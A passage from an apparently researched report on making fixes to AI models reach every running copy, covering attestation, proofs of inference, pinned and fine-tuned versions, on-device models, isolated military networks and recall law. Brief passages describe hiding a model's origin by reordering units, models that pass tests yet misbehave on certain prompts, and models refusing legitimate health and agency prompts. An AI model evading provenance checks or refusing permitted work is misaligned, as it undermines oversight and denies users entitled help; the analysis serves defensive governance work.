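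| Four models with 1 to 2 billion weights | 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| A model with 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Llama-2-70B | A sample of one inference | 13.9 hours | *Seal, Then Sample* |

The technique is improving quickly. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 13 billion weights, about six times the 131 seconds in *zkLLMPoT*. That is still far too slow to prove every answer of a busy chatbot, but a lab could prove a small random sample and deliver the proofs later.

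The figure for Llama-2-70B includes about 13.5 hours of running the model in a form suitable for proofs. The system divides the calculation into 163 chunks and proves five of them. Sealing a record of the calculation and proving those five took 21 minutes. A verifier can then check the result in 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

Sampling can miss an error. If a fix retrained only a small part of the model, only one chunk might be wrong, and a random sample of five would have a 3.1% chance of including it. The lab would need to prove 97 answers for a 95% chance of catching the error, which would take about eight weeks on one machine. A server that used old weights throughout would be much easier to catch, because almost any chunk would fail.

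*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that provides less certainty and keeps less secret. The provider seals a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals one path through the network, including the weights along it. The verifier can check this path in about 12 milliseconds.

The calculation in the proof also differs from the one that customers use. The prover first converts the model's weights and internal values to whole numbers, because these proofs require them. A valid proof for the converted model doesn't show that the ordinary GPU version gave the same answer. For the proof to cover what customers receive, the lab would have to send them the converted model's answers.

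### Copies that don't take part

Suppose all 130 copies on a lab's list pass attestation. The researcher's forgotten copy from the earlier example, number 131, would still be running the old configuration, and nobody would have requested an attestation from it. Recomputation would miss it too, because the verifier would have none of its answers. A zero-knowledge proof for an answer from copy 12 provides no information about copy 131.

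Attestation makes it possible to count the copies that take part, because each chip signs with its own key and one server can't easily pose as several. If the lab also keeps a list of all its machines, as Apple does for its service on Google Cloud, it can look for machines that have not produced a statement, but this check misses any machine left off the list. Apple (2026) published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over the system that prepares servers for Private Cloud Compute. An examination like this can give outsiders some confidence in how servers join the fleet, but it doesn't check for copies of a model elsewhere.

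A lab can also make unlisted copies harder to create by storing the weights only in encrypted form and giving the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. The key server's records would then list every machine that had been able to load the model. This would not affect weights already copied without encryption, or stop a machine that already had the model in memory from running it. A stolen attestation key could also defeat the scheme.

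### If clients refused unattested servers

The best protection against unknown copies is for users' software to send requests only to servers whose attestation shows an approved configuration. Apple's devices already work this way. The lab wouldn't have to find a forgotten server, because clients that check would never send it a request. Coverage by requests would be 100% for those clients if the approved configuration included the fix and the attestation was genuine.

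This protection depends on the software at the user's end:

| Copy | Would refusal by clients stop its answers? |
|---|---|
| Server behind the lab's own chat app | Yes, if the app checks and no longer accepts the old version |
| Server behind the lab's API | Only for customers whose programs check |
| Contractor's demonstration server that a hospital uses | No, unless the hospital's software checks |
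| Researcher's internal copy | Only if the lab's internal tools check |
| Copy on a phone or on someone's own computer | No, because the user doesn't need a remote server |

The client also has to check that the server's configuration is current. An app last updated before the fix might still accept the old version. The lab could avoid this by issuing a signed list of approved configurations that expires after 24 hours. Once it removed the old configuration from the list, clients would stop using stale servers within a day, even if nobody had found them. But if the system that issues the list failed for more than a day, every client would refuse every server, including the ones with the fix. A longer expiry time would reduce that risk but let stale servers keep answering for longer.

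## Do pinned versions, partner clouds and fine-tuned models receive the fix?

A fix to a model's weights doesn't automatically reach pinned versions, partner clouds or fine-tuned models, so a lab can have a complete list of copies and still be unable to correct some of them. A customer may have asked for a version that never changes, another company may host the model and update it on its own schedule, or someone may have built a new model from the old one.

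### What pinning keeps out

Customers pin a version by calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Suppose a clinic spends two months testing the medical chatbot on 3,000 patient questions. The results apply only to the version it tested, so the clinic pins that snapshot. The lab later retrains the model to remove the double-dose advice and releases the corrected weights under a new name. The clinic's program still calls the old name, so its patients keep getting the double-dose advice.

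A pinned version may be unable to receive a behavior fix because the provider has promised not to change it. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model on Azure are fixed, and that security patches to the software running it don't affect its outputs. A behavior fix has to change outputs, so it needs either a new version or a change outside the model.

A safety classifier is one such change, but it works only on requests that pass through it, and on some services the customer decides whether they do. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, in November 2026 the company gave API customers a safety check like the one in its app, but they have to switch it on. DeepSeek tells anyone who serves the public to do so. Improvements to the check won't reach customers who leave it off.

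Each request to a pinned model specifies a snapshot, so a lab can easily work out from its logs what share of requests still go to the old version and which customers send them. Customers can do the same for their own programs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how to export a company's usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies an account or program. This can reveal a forgotten program that still calls an old model.

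### When a pinned version has to end

If a customer never moves, a faulty snapshot keeps running until the provider retires it. The main services have different rules for this.

| Service | Usual minimum notice | Shorter notice for serious problems | If the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months, or 3 for specialized variants | Yes, for safety or compliance | Requests fail |
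| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Not stated | Requests fail |
| Azure | 60 days, with a date set at launch | Yes, for security or compliance | Standard deployments move to a newer model unless the customer opted out |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months, or 45 days for some newer models | Stated for one OpenAI model | Requests fail |
| Google's Vertex AI | None stated; Google sets a date after the next version appears | Not stated | Requests fail, unless the program uses an alias |

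If the clinic sends 10,000 requests a day and one in 10,000 gets the dangerous advice, a 60-day notice period allows about 60 more harmful answers, and a six-month period allows about 180. The safety exceptions could prevent most of these. Microsoft's exception covers "compliance or security issues", but it is unclear whether bad medical advice would count.

The stated minimums don't always hold. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, sets a minimum of six months between the first warning and shutdown, but several Claude models in some Asian regions got 34 days. Neither company's schedule gives a reason for the shorter notice.

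Azure customers with a standard deployment can choose to upgrade when Microsoft sets a new default version, to upgrade only when the current version retires, or never to upgrade automatically. The first setting brings in a fix soonest, provided the new default contains it. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working when its version retires. Customers who reserve capacity have to upgrade their deployments themselves. Microsoft rolls out automatic upgrades region by region, so old and new versions run side by side for a time.

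Some copies can stay in use after a model's retirement date. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, and a Bedrock customer can make a private arrangement with the model's developer. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again one day. A lab therefore has to keep an old version in its inventory for as long as any private deployment remains.

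### One model, several end dates

A developer's partners may keep serving a model after the developer stops. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. That date applies to most Bedrock regions, but according to AWS's schedule, the model was due to run until November 13 in five others and until November 27 in Canada, 221 days after Anthropic retired it. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gives August 23 as the scheduled shutdown date for the version that Google manages.

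Other models show similar gaps between the developer's end date and the date in AWS's schedule:

| Model | Developer's own API | Bedrock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | July 21, 2025 | November 27, 2026 (Canada) | 494 days |
| Cohere's Command R, March 2024 version | September 15, 2025 | August 19, 2026 | 338 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | January 8, 2027 | 156 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | April 8, 2027 | 129 days |

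Calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API now return an error, but the model still runs on Bedrock.

The gaps between these retirements show that a developer can't assume a faulty version is gone once it has withdrawn its own copies. They also make checking harder, because outsiders can no longer compare the partner's copy with the developer's. These retirements weren't fixes, since Anthropic retires models mainly to free capacity for new ones, and running for another 143 days doesn't in itself make a model dangerous.

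Customers can't tell which retirement dates apply from the name of the cloud alone. Amazon's cloud offers Claude through Bedrock, where AWS sets the dates, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates on its own schedule. Google Cloud has the same division. Anthropic emails customers of its own API about a retirement, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. The model's name may not help either. Cohere's command-r-03-2024 is called cohere.command-r-v1:0 on Bedrock, which leaves out the date.

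A newer arrangement could close such gaps. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement terms on Bedrock, including the exceptions for safety. OpenAI could therefore presumably withdraw the model quickly from both Bedrock and its own platform if it had to.

### An alias that keeps moving

Customers who call an alias get each new version automatically. This delivers fixes quickly, but a check on the alias soon goes out of date.

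Users of deepseek-chat had complained that the model mixed Chinese and English and sometimes produced odd characters. On September 22, 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus to address this, and every program that called deepseek-chat got it. Seven days later, DeepSeek pointed the deepseek-chat alias to V3.2-Exp, an experimental model. A customer who confirmed the fix on September 25 would have tested a version that the alias stopped using four days later.

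After the ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall counted, DeepSeek moved the alias once more, to V4-Flash in April 2026, and scheduled its retirement for July 24. DeepSeek has also changed the model behind newer names, even ones that contain a version number. At first, deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview. On July 31 DeepSeek replaced the preview with a retrained model, and on September 10 it began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

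In July, DeepSeek upgraded V4-Flash for API customers but left the models in its app and on its website unchanged. If the retraining had removed a harmful behavior, an API test would have shown the improvement, but people using the app would still have encountered it.

Some names are hard to classify as aliases or snapshots. In May 2026 Google Cloud listed gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, and listed gemini-2.5-pro as an alias for itself. Customers who use gemini-2.5-pro get a fixed version for now, but under Google's rule an alias moves when a new stable version appears. Groq, another host, redirects requests for older Llama models to newer ones, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

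### Customers' fine-tuned models after the base retires

Whether a fine-tuned model remains available after its base model is retired can depend on the cloud. One example is the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which both OpenAI and Microsoft let customers fine-tune. The Azure dates come from Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026.

| Event | OpenAI's API | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Base model ends | January 14, 2027 | October 1, 2026 |
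| Existing customers can no longer train new versions | January 6, 2027 | April 1, 2027 at the earliest |
| Fine-tuned versions end | January 14, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |

An Azure customer could therefore train a new derivative of GPT-4o in March 2027, five months after the base model retired. That derivative would probably inherit a fault found in the base model today.

Microsoft extended the dates because customers wanted more time. In the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) reports that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions of the two models. Each of those customers has at least one model that a correction to GPT-4o wouldn't change.

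Bedrock stops new fine-tuning jobs once AWS announces that a base model will retire. Customers can keep running the models they tuned earlier and create new deployments of them, so the number of outdated copies can grow during the base model's last months. AWS urges customers to switch to another model before the base model retires.

Google's practice is less clear from public sources. A customer, dflorez, posted a notice from Google that lists fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 as discontinued along with the base model. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, another customer, Cristobal, reported that a tuned model showed the base model's end date as its own. The reply on Google's forum didn't confirm whether the tuned model would stop working on that date.

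According to Cohere's *Deprecations*, the company shut down every model that customers had fine-tuned from command-r-03-2024 on March 8, 2025, six months before it shut down the base model itself. In September it cut off access to all the remaining fine-tuned models. Shutting down fine-tuned models reliably removes inherited faults from Cohere's own service, but customers lose the models they trained.

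A provider can also move a customer's fine-tuned model to a newer base. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page, describes a command that does this, apparently by repeating the customer's tuning job on the new base. For moves from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5, Google put the new model at the same address by default, so the customer's programs would start using it without being changed. A command like this could deliver a fix, but the customer would still need to test the new model.

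### Why correcting a base model leaves its derivatives unchanged

If θ is the faulty base model's weights and the lab's fix changes them by φ, the corrected base has weights θ + φ. A customer who fine-tuned the faulty base before the fix has a model with weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the change from fine-tuning. That sum doesn't include φ, so releasing the corrected base doesn't change the customer's model.

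The repair depends on how someone made the derivative:

| Derivative | What the owner has | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | A complete new set of weights | Repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, or add φ |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights for use with the base | Load it with the corrected base |
| Merge | A combination of several models' weights | Correct every affected parent and merge again |
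| Distilled model | New weights, often in a different arrangement | Remove the bad answers from the training data and train again |
| Quantized copy | The base model's weights, rounded | Quantize the corrected weights |

To apply the fix to a model that uses an adapter, the owner only has to replace the base model. This produces the weights θ + φ + Δ, the same as adding φ to a full fine-tune. In both cases, Δ was trained to work with the faulty base and may not work as well with the corrected one.

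A merged model gets only part of the fix if only some of its parents are corrected. If someone averaged two derivatives of the faulty base, replacing one with a corrected version and averaging again adds only half of φ.

A distilled model's weights don't correspond to the larger model's, so φ can't be added to them. The distilled model's owner has to find the harmful answers in the training data, and that data may no longer exist.

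Quantization can distort a fix. Suppose stored weights can only be multiples of 0.1, and the fix adds 0.01 to each weight. About nine in ten weights round to the same value as before, and the rest change by 0.1. The average change is correct, but individual weights change by too little or too much. The owner therefore needs to test the fix again after quantizing.

### Carrying a correction over to derivatives

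Retraining every fine-tuned model is expensive, and the lab usually doesn't have the customers' training data. So researchers have developed patches that an operator can add to many models fine-tuned from the same base.

*TRACE* (2026) presents a patch for companies that host customers' models. The provider optimizes the patch once, freezes it, and adds it to each customer's weights:

θ_deploy = θ_ft + φ*

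Here θ_ft is the customer's fine-tuned model and φ* is the patch. The provider doesn't need the customer's data, and it doesn't have to run safety tests or adjust the patch's strength for each model. For a service with hundreds of fine-tuned models, one patch would replace hundreds of separate repairs. Providers can also use the patch in existing, more complicated methods of combining weights.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a method for people who download a fine-tuned model from a site such as Hugging Face and don't have the original training recipe. The method finds a direction (a pattern in the model's internal activity) associated with safe behavior in the original base model, then turns it into a small weight update for models fine-tuned from that base. The update requires no further training, and an operator can remove it later.

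A patch can be applied exactly to a fine-tuned model and still fail to remove the behavior. Suppose a model gives the double-dose advice whenever a score, the product of two weights, exceeds 4. In the faulty base model the weights are 2 and 3, so the score is 6. The fix lowers the first weight to 1, which reduces the score to 3 and stops the advice. If a customer's fine-tuning had already raised the second weight to 5, the same fix leaves the customer's model with a score of 5, and it still gives the advice.

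Real models have billions of weights and multiply values together in many steps, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. A patch therefore needs testing on derivatives as well as on the base model. *TRACE* claims to avoid calibration for each model, but only within the kind of fine-tuning the patch was built for.

Both methods aim to restore safe behavior in general, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than to correct a single medical fact. A model that recommends a double dose has a fact wrong, so a patch that makes it more cautious might leave the wrong advice in place or stop it from answering ordinary questions about medicines. A lab that wants to distribute a narrow correction would probably have to build a patch for that fault, then test a sample of derivatives for both the fault and performance on the customer's usual tasks.

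Later training can also undo a fix, as *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* found for stock-phrase refusals. A customer who fine-tunes a patched model again therefore needs to repeat the test afterward.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that has published a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the earlier one. For example, Microsoft's WizardLM-2 team released the model's weights in April 2024 under a license that let anyone copy and modify them. The team took them down within about a day, explaining on X that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded copies to Hugging Face, where anyone could still get them.

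The team withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missing test, though no one had shown that the model was unusually toxic. If the test had then found a serious fault, the team could have published a corrected model and a warning, but it could not have told everyone who had a copy, because people could share the files without leaving a record.

Publicly shared models have too many owners to contact one by one. Hugging Face alone has millions of public models, and many will be derivatives of a few popular base models. Download counts don't measure how many copies are still running, because someone may download a model ten times for testing, or download it once and install it on a thousand servers.

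### Tracing a model's ancestry

Repairing a faulty model's derivatives requires finding them first. Their publishers often name the parent model in the documentation, but they can leave it out or name the wrong one.

If the weights are available, a tester can compare them directly. One measure is cosine similarity, which treats each set of weights as a long list of numbers, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

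Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of n numbers, centered on zero, usually score within a few multiples of 1/√n. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, so unrelated models should score around 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned copy scores close to 1. Quantized copies also score high, because rounding changes each number only slightly.

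A high score shows that two models are related, but two fine-tuned versions of the same base also resemble each other. To check on a fix, the tester needs to know whether a derivative came from the faulty base or the corrected one. If the lab has published both, the tester can subtract the faulty base from the derivative, giving d, and calculate how much of the fix is in the difference:

k = (d · φ) / |φ|²

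k should be close to 0 if the derivative came from the faulty base, where d is just Δ, and close to 1 if it came from the corrected base, where d is φ + Δ. Other changes add noise to k, of about |Δ| / (|φ|√n) when they are unrelated to the fix. For a fix that changes 7 billion weights, k would typically be off by about 0.001 even if fine-tuning moved the weights 100 times as far as the fix did. A value near 0.5 could mean that someone merged a corrected model with an uncorrected one, or that later training undid part of the fix.

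A tester can use this calculation to decide which derivative models to examine first, but it can't show whether the bad behavior is present, as the example with two multiplied weights illustrates.

Someone can hide a model's origin from a simple weight comparison by reordering the model's internal units. Many units can be reordered without changing the model's answers, as long as their connections move with them. The weights then no longer line up with the parent's, so the similarity can fall to almost zero. A tester has to match the units before comparing the weights.

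For distilled models and those behind an API, testers have to compare answers instead. A distilled model may have picked up its teacher's unusual mistakes, but shared mistakes are weaker evidence than shared weights, because unrelated models may have learned the same error from the same website.

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false matches when it covers a large collection. Suppose a test detects 90% of a base model's derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If 1,000 models in a collection of 100,000 are derivatives, the test flags 900 derivatives and about 990 unrelated models, so more than half of its matches are wrong. The lab could use the test to make a shortlist, but it would need other evidence before telling a publisher that a model has an inherited fault.

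### Should providers force customers to update?

Customers have good reasons to want control over updates. A new version changes many things besides the behavior being fixed. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from standard Azure deployments in March 2026, it moved customers to GPT-5.1, a different generation of model. An update can also introduce a fault, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did, and customers on a pinned snapshot avoid such faults. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model also takes it away from researchers who need it for comparisons, and believes that retirement itself creates some safety risks.

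The main argument for forcing an update is that the customer often isn't the person at risk. The clinic benefits from a stable chatbot, but its patients take the double dose and can't tell which snapshot the advice came from. The clinic may not know about the fault, since few developers mark safety-related changes in their release notes.

That argument seems stronger when the fault could injure someone. The clinic's two months of testing are then no longer a reason to keep the snapshot, because the tests evidently missed a dangerous error. For a fault like the goblins, forcing an update would cause more trouble than it prevented.

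A lab could reduce the conflict by giving customers a corrected snapshot that differs from the old one as little as possible. The clinic could then rerun its 3,000 questions and look only at the answers that had changed. But this would be a lot of work for the lab. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two more that were marked for retirement but still running. If all 18 shared a fault, Anthropic would have to retrain and test each one separately.

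One classifier could cover all 18, at least on services that route requests through it. For a dangerous fault, a lab could sensibly turn on the classifier immediately, then release corrected snapshots of the most popular models and give customers a deadline of days or weeks to move. OpenAI's and Microsoft's exceptions allow shorter deadlines in some cases. On Bedrock, a lab would generally need AWS to agree, which is easier to arrange in a contract beforehand than during an emergency.

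Fine-tuned models also raise a question of consent, because the customer paid for the training and may have tested the result. Patching the weights changes the customer's model, even if the host never looks at the customer's data. The host could let customers try the patched version first and keep the original for comparison, then set a deadline for switching if the fault is serious. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish the correction and ask them to install it.

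## How do fixes reach phones, laptops and isolated networks?

A company that builds a model into its own browser or operating system can send out a corrected version, but each device has to connect, download it and install it. Isolated networks are harder to update, because the developer may have no connection to them and the customer decides when to install a new version.

### How built-in models get updates

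Google, Apple and Microsoft each supply a small language model that runs on the user's device. Many apps share the same model, so one update can correct a fault in all of those apps. The update arrives differently on each system.

| Model | How a new version arrives | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Chrome checks when the browser starts, then downloads in the background | A browser that stays open for weeks |
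| Gemini Nano on Android | A system service called AICore downloads it in the background | A phone that is rarely online |
| Apple's on-device model | With an operating system update | An owner who postpones the update |
| Phi Silica on Windows | Windows Update installs it as a separate component | A PC without the latest cumulative Windows update |

Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the first download usually starts when an application calls a feature that needs the model. Chrome tests the device's graphics processor and picks a variant of Gemini Nano to suit it, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion weights. Two laptops with the same version of Chrome can therefore run different models, and Google would have to correct both.

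Each update is a complete new download, and Chrome keeps using the old model until the download finishes, so a slow connection prolongs the old behavior. When disk space runs low, Chrome deletes its copy of the model, outdated or not, and doesn't download the model again until an application requests it.

Some Chrome features add an adapter to the base model. Chrome checks for new adapters every day, so a corrected adapter can reach a browser that nobody has restarted for a month, but a new base model would have to wait for a restart. A new base model also always needs new adapters, so Google has to prepare both before it can correct the base model.

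On Android, AICore manages adapters and safety features as well as the model, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. *What Is Android AICore (Gemini Nano)?*, from jetstream.blog, reports that AICore keeps both the old and new versions of the model for up to three days after an update. During that time, a scan of the phone's storage could find the faulty weights even though the phone was running the corrected ones.

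Apple's on-device model changes only when the owner updates the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists new models in versions 26.4 and 27. An Apple engineer confirmed in the forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that apps can't detect which model a phone has, so developers check the operating system version instead. This check is becoming less precise because Apple's newest on-device model comes in two forms for different hardware.

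An update also makes it harder to compare old and new behavior. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's answers in advance, because Apple includes the older model only in its beta program. Someone who wants to find prompts that distinguish a fixed phone from an outdated one has to start before the update or keep a phone that hasn't been updated.

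Developers could also train adapters for Apple's model, but each adapter worked with only one version of it. Apple stopped supporting adapters in version 27, according to its reply in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. If a health app's developer had used an adapter to stop the double-dose advice, updating the phone would remove that fix, and the developer would have to replace it with a prompt or a filter inside the app.

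Microsoft releases its Phi Silica model separately for different processors. *KB5090934* covers version 1.2604.515.0 for PCs with Intel chips, and *KB5096568* covers version 1.2605.856.0 for PCs with Qualcomm chips. A company with both kinds of PC therefore can't check them all against one version number. Owners can look up the installed version in the PC's update history, but they can't uninstall the model while they wait for a fix. Notebookcheck reports that Phi Silica is among the eight of Windows' nine AI components that can't be removed.

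The companies can presumably count downloads of each version, since the files come from their own servers, but they can't tell from that count how many devices still use an older model. Websites and apps usually have even less information. On a mailing list for Chrome developers, Steiner wrote that Chrome hides the model version from web pages on purpose (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). The reason is probably privacy, because a version number is one more detail that websites could use to recognize returning visitors. A medical website that relies on Gemini Nano would have to send a test prompt to find out whether a visitor's browser has the fix.

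### From an adoption figure to stale devices

Published adoption figures usually count devices by operating system version, so they can miscount stale models. Suppose 200 million phones have a faulty built-in model, and the fix arrives in version 26.4. A chart shows 90% of these phones on version 26, which suggests that only the other 20 million are stale. But if a fifth of the phones on version 26 have not gone past 26.3, another 36 million still have the old model. In total, 56 million phones are stale, and the fix has reached 72% of copies.

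Most of those phones will update eventually. Suppose that 10 million never will, and that the number of others still waiting halves every three weeks. After t weeks, the number of stale phones in millions is

10 + 46 × (1/2)^(t/3)

The fix reaches 43 million phones in the first 12 weeks, leaving about 12.9 million stale. After 24 weeks, about 10.2 million are still stale. Waiting longer would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining phones will never update.

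The company may not see all of those 10 million phones. If 4 million of them never go online, its statistics cover only the other 196 million phones. After 24 weeks it would count 6.2 million stale phones and report 96.8% coverage, when the true figure is 94.9%.

The phones that never update need different remedies depending on the cause. Someone has to connect an offline phone, and an owner can free space on a full one. An unsupported phone can't install the new operating system, so the manufacturer would have to release a special update for the old version.

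Some owners refuse updates, sometimes for good reasons. In the forum thread *Model-level refusal regression on iOS 27 beta for health app prompts*, a developer describes an app that summarizes users' glucose and menstrual cycle data. It worked reliably on iOS 26, but after an update to the second beta of iOS 27, the model refused every prompt, even though the device, code and prompts were the same. A person who depends on that app would reasonably stay on iOS 26 until the problem was solved, and would miss any fixes in the newer model.

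### Models on isolated networks

Some customers run models on their own hardware, sometimes on networks with no internet connection. Someone typically carries a fix into these networks on a disk, and the customer's staff check, test and install it. If a customer installs new releases every 90 days and tests each one for 30 days first, a fix that arrives at a random time takes about 75 days on average to be installed. The developer learns that the fix is in place only if the customer reports it.

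A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) has produced unusually detailed evidence about one such arrangement. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged that decision in two courts.

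The government argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by switching off Claude or sending harmful updates, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In a court filing quoted there, Anthropic's Ramasamy denied that the company had any "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and wrote that its staff could not log into the department's systems to make changes.

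On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to deployed copies, and notes that the government had retreated from its earlier argument that it did. Claude Gov has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block anything. Anthropic also can't enforce its usage rules on the department by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model.

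These facts helped Anthropic in court, but they also mean that it can't repair deployed copies of Claude Gov by itself. If the model gave dangerous advice, Anthropic could train and offer a corrected version, but it would have to rely on the department or a partner to install it and report whether the advice had stopped.

Commercial copies used by government are easier to correct. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The court found that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

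On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, under a different and broader law. On the point about a kill switch, the majority wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

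The two rulings are compatible on the technical question. A developer may be unable to change a running copy but still decide how the next version behaves. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Distrust affects fixes too, because a corrected version reaches the customer the same way a sabotaged one would. A customer that distrusts the developer has to test each new version thoroughly or keep the old one with its known faults.

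Anthropic argued in April that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them, Axios reported. Such tests can catch ordinary faults but protect less well against deliberate ones. Dubiński and colleagues showed in experiments that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave when prompts resemble its training data.

The dispute also shows how hard it can be to list every copy in a large organization. Defense contractors sell the government products that contain Claude or that they built with it. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court accepted that the department could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use by every prime contractor. To confirm that a fix had reached all those products, the department would need to do much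 of that examination.

### What can be done about copies that stay behind

A vendor can limit the harm from stale copies in at least four ways, each with its own costs.

| Remedy | Cost in privacy | Cost in reliability | Cost in user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that updates separately from the model | Small, unless the filter reports what it blocks | A faulty filter can block harmless requests | Behavior can change without notice |
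| Servers that refuse old versions | The device has to reveal its version | Devices that can't update lose features | Owners must update to keep those features |
| A block on reinstalling old versions | Very small | Engineers can't easily undo a bad update | Owners can't return to a version they preferred |
| A license that expires unless renewed | Renewals can reveal which devices are in use | A long time offline can stop a working model | The vendor can disable a model the owner already has |

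A filter is much smaller than a model, so it can reach devices that would struggle to install a new model. Gemini Nano takes up to 4 gigabytes in Chrome, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. A 20-megabyte filter would be 200 times smaller. The vendor still has to test the filter with every model version in use, since each may word the same bad advice differently.

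Filters that change silently can also cause trouble. In the thread *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests that used to work began triggering Apple's safety filter around the release of version 26.5. The developer first heard of the problem from users. Apple invited the developer to report any false alarms but didn't confirm that the filter had changed, so it is unclear whether an update was responsible.

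Many assistants answer simple requests on the device and send harder ones to a server. The server can refuse requests from devices with an old model and tell their owners to update. This pushes people who have been postponing the update to install it, but the old model keeps working offline. People whose phones are out of support would lose access to the server, with no update available to restore it. A vendor could have the server handle all requests from those phones, but text that used to stay on the phone would then leave it.

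Phones, like servers, can enforce a minimum permitted version. If a phone keeps the minimum in protected storage and can only raise it, then once the phone installs model 12 and raises the minimum to 12, it can't run model 11 again, even from a backup. The vendor could delay raising the minimum for three days, which is how long AICore keeps the old model, so that the phone could still go back if the new one didn't work. Phones that never install model 12 can keep running model 11.

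Only an expiring license can stop a copy that never reconnects, and the vendor has to build it in before the fault appears. Suppose each license lasts 30 days and the device renews it after 20. If the vendor stops renewing licenses for a faulty version, the copies stop 10 to 30 days later, or about 20 on average. The ten spare days protect users if the renewal service fails. A seven-day license would stop faulty copies sooner, but it would also stop the model on a ship out of contact for two weeks.

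The device needs a clock that its owner can't set back, or the license might never expire. Someone with full control of the machine could also remove the license check from the software. To protect privacy, the vendor could publish the same signed renewal for everyone, so a device could download it without identifying itself.

On a military network, a license that the developer has to renew would be close to the kill switch that the Pentagon feared. The customer could hold the renewal key instead. The developer then couldn't force anyone to install a fix, but a forgotten copy would still stop working when its license expired.

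## What proof do law and product-recall practice demand?

When a company leaves faulty copies running, a regulator may be able to order it to correct or withdraw the product. The EU already has such powers over AI, but as of December 2026 neither its AI Act nor the main US state laws on advanced AI require a company to prove that a correction reached every copy. The older US recall systems for medical products and cars do measure how much of a recall has been completed.

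### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall applies to systems already made available to deployers, the people and organizations that use them professionally. It is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

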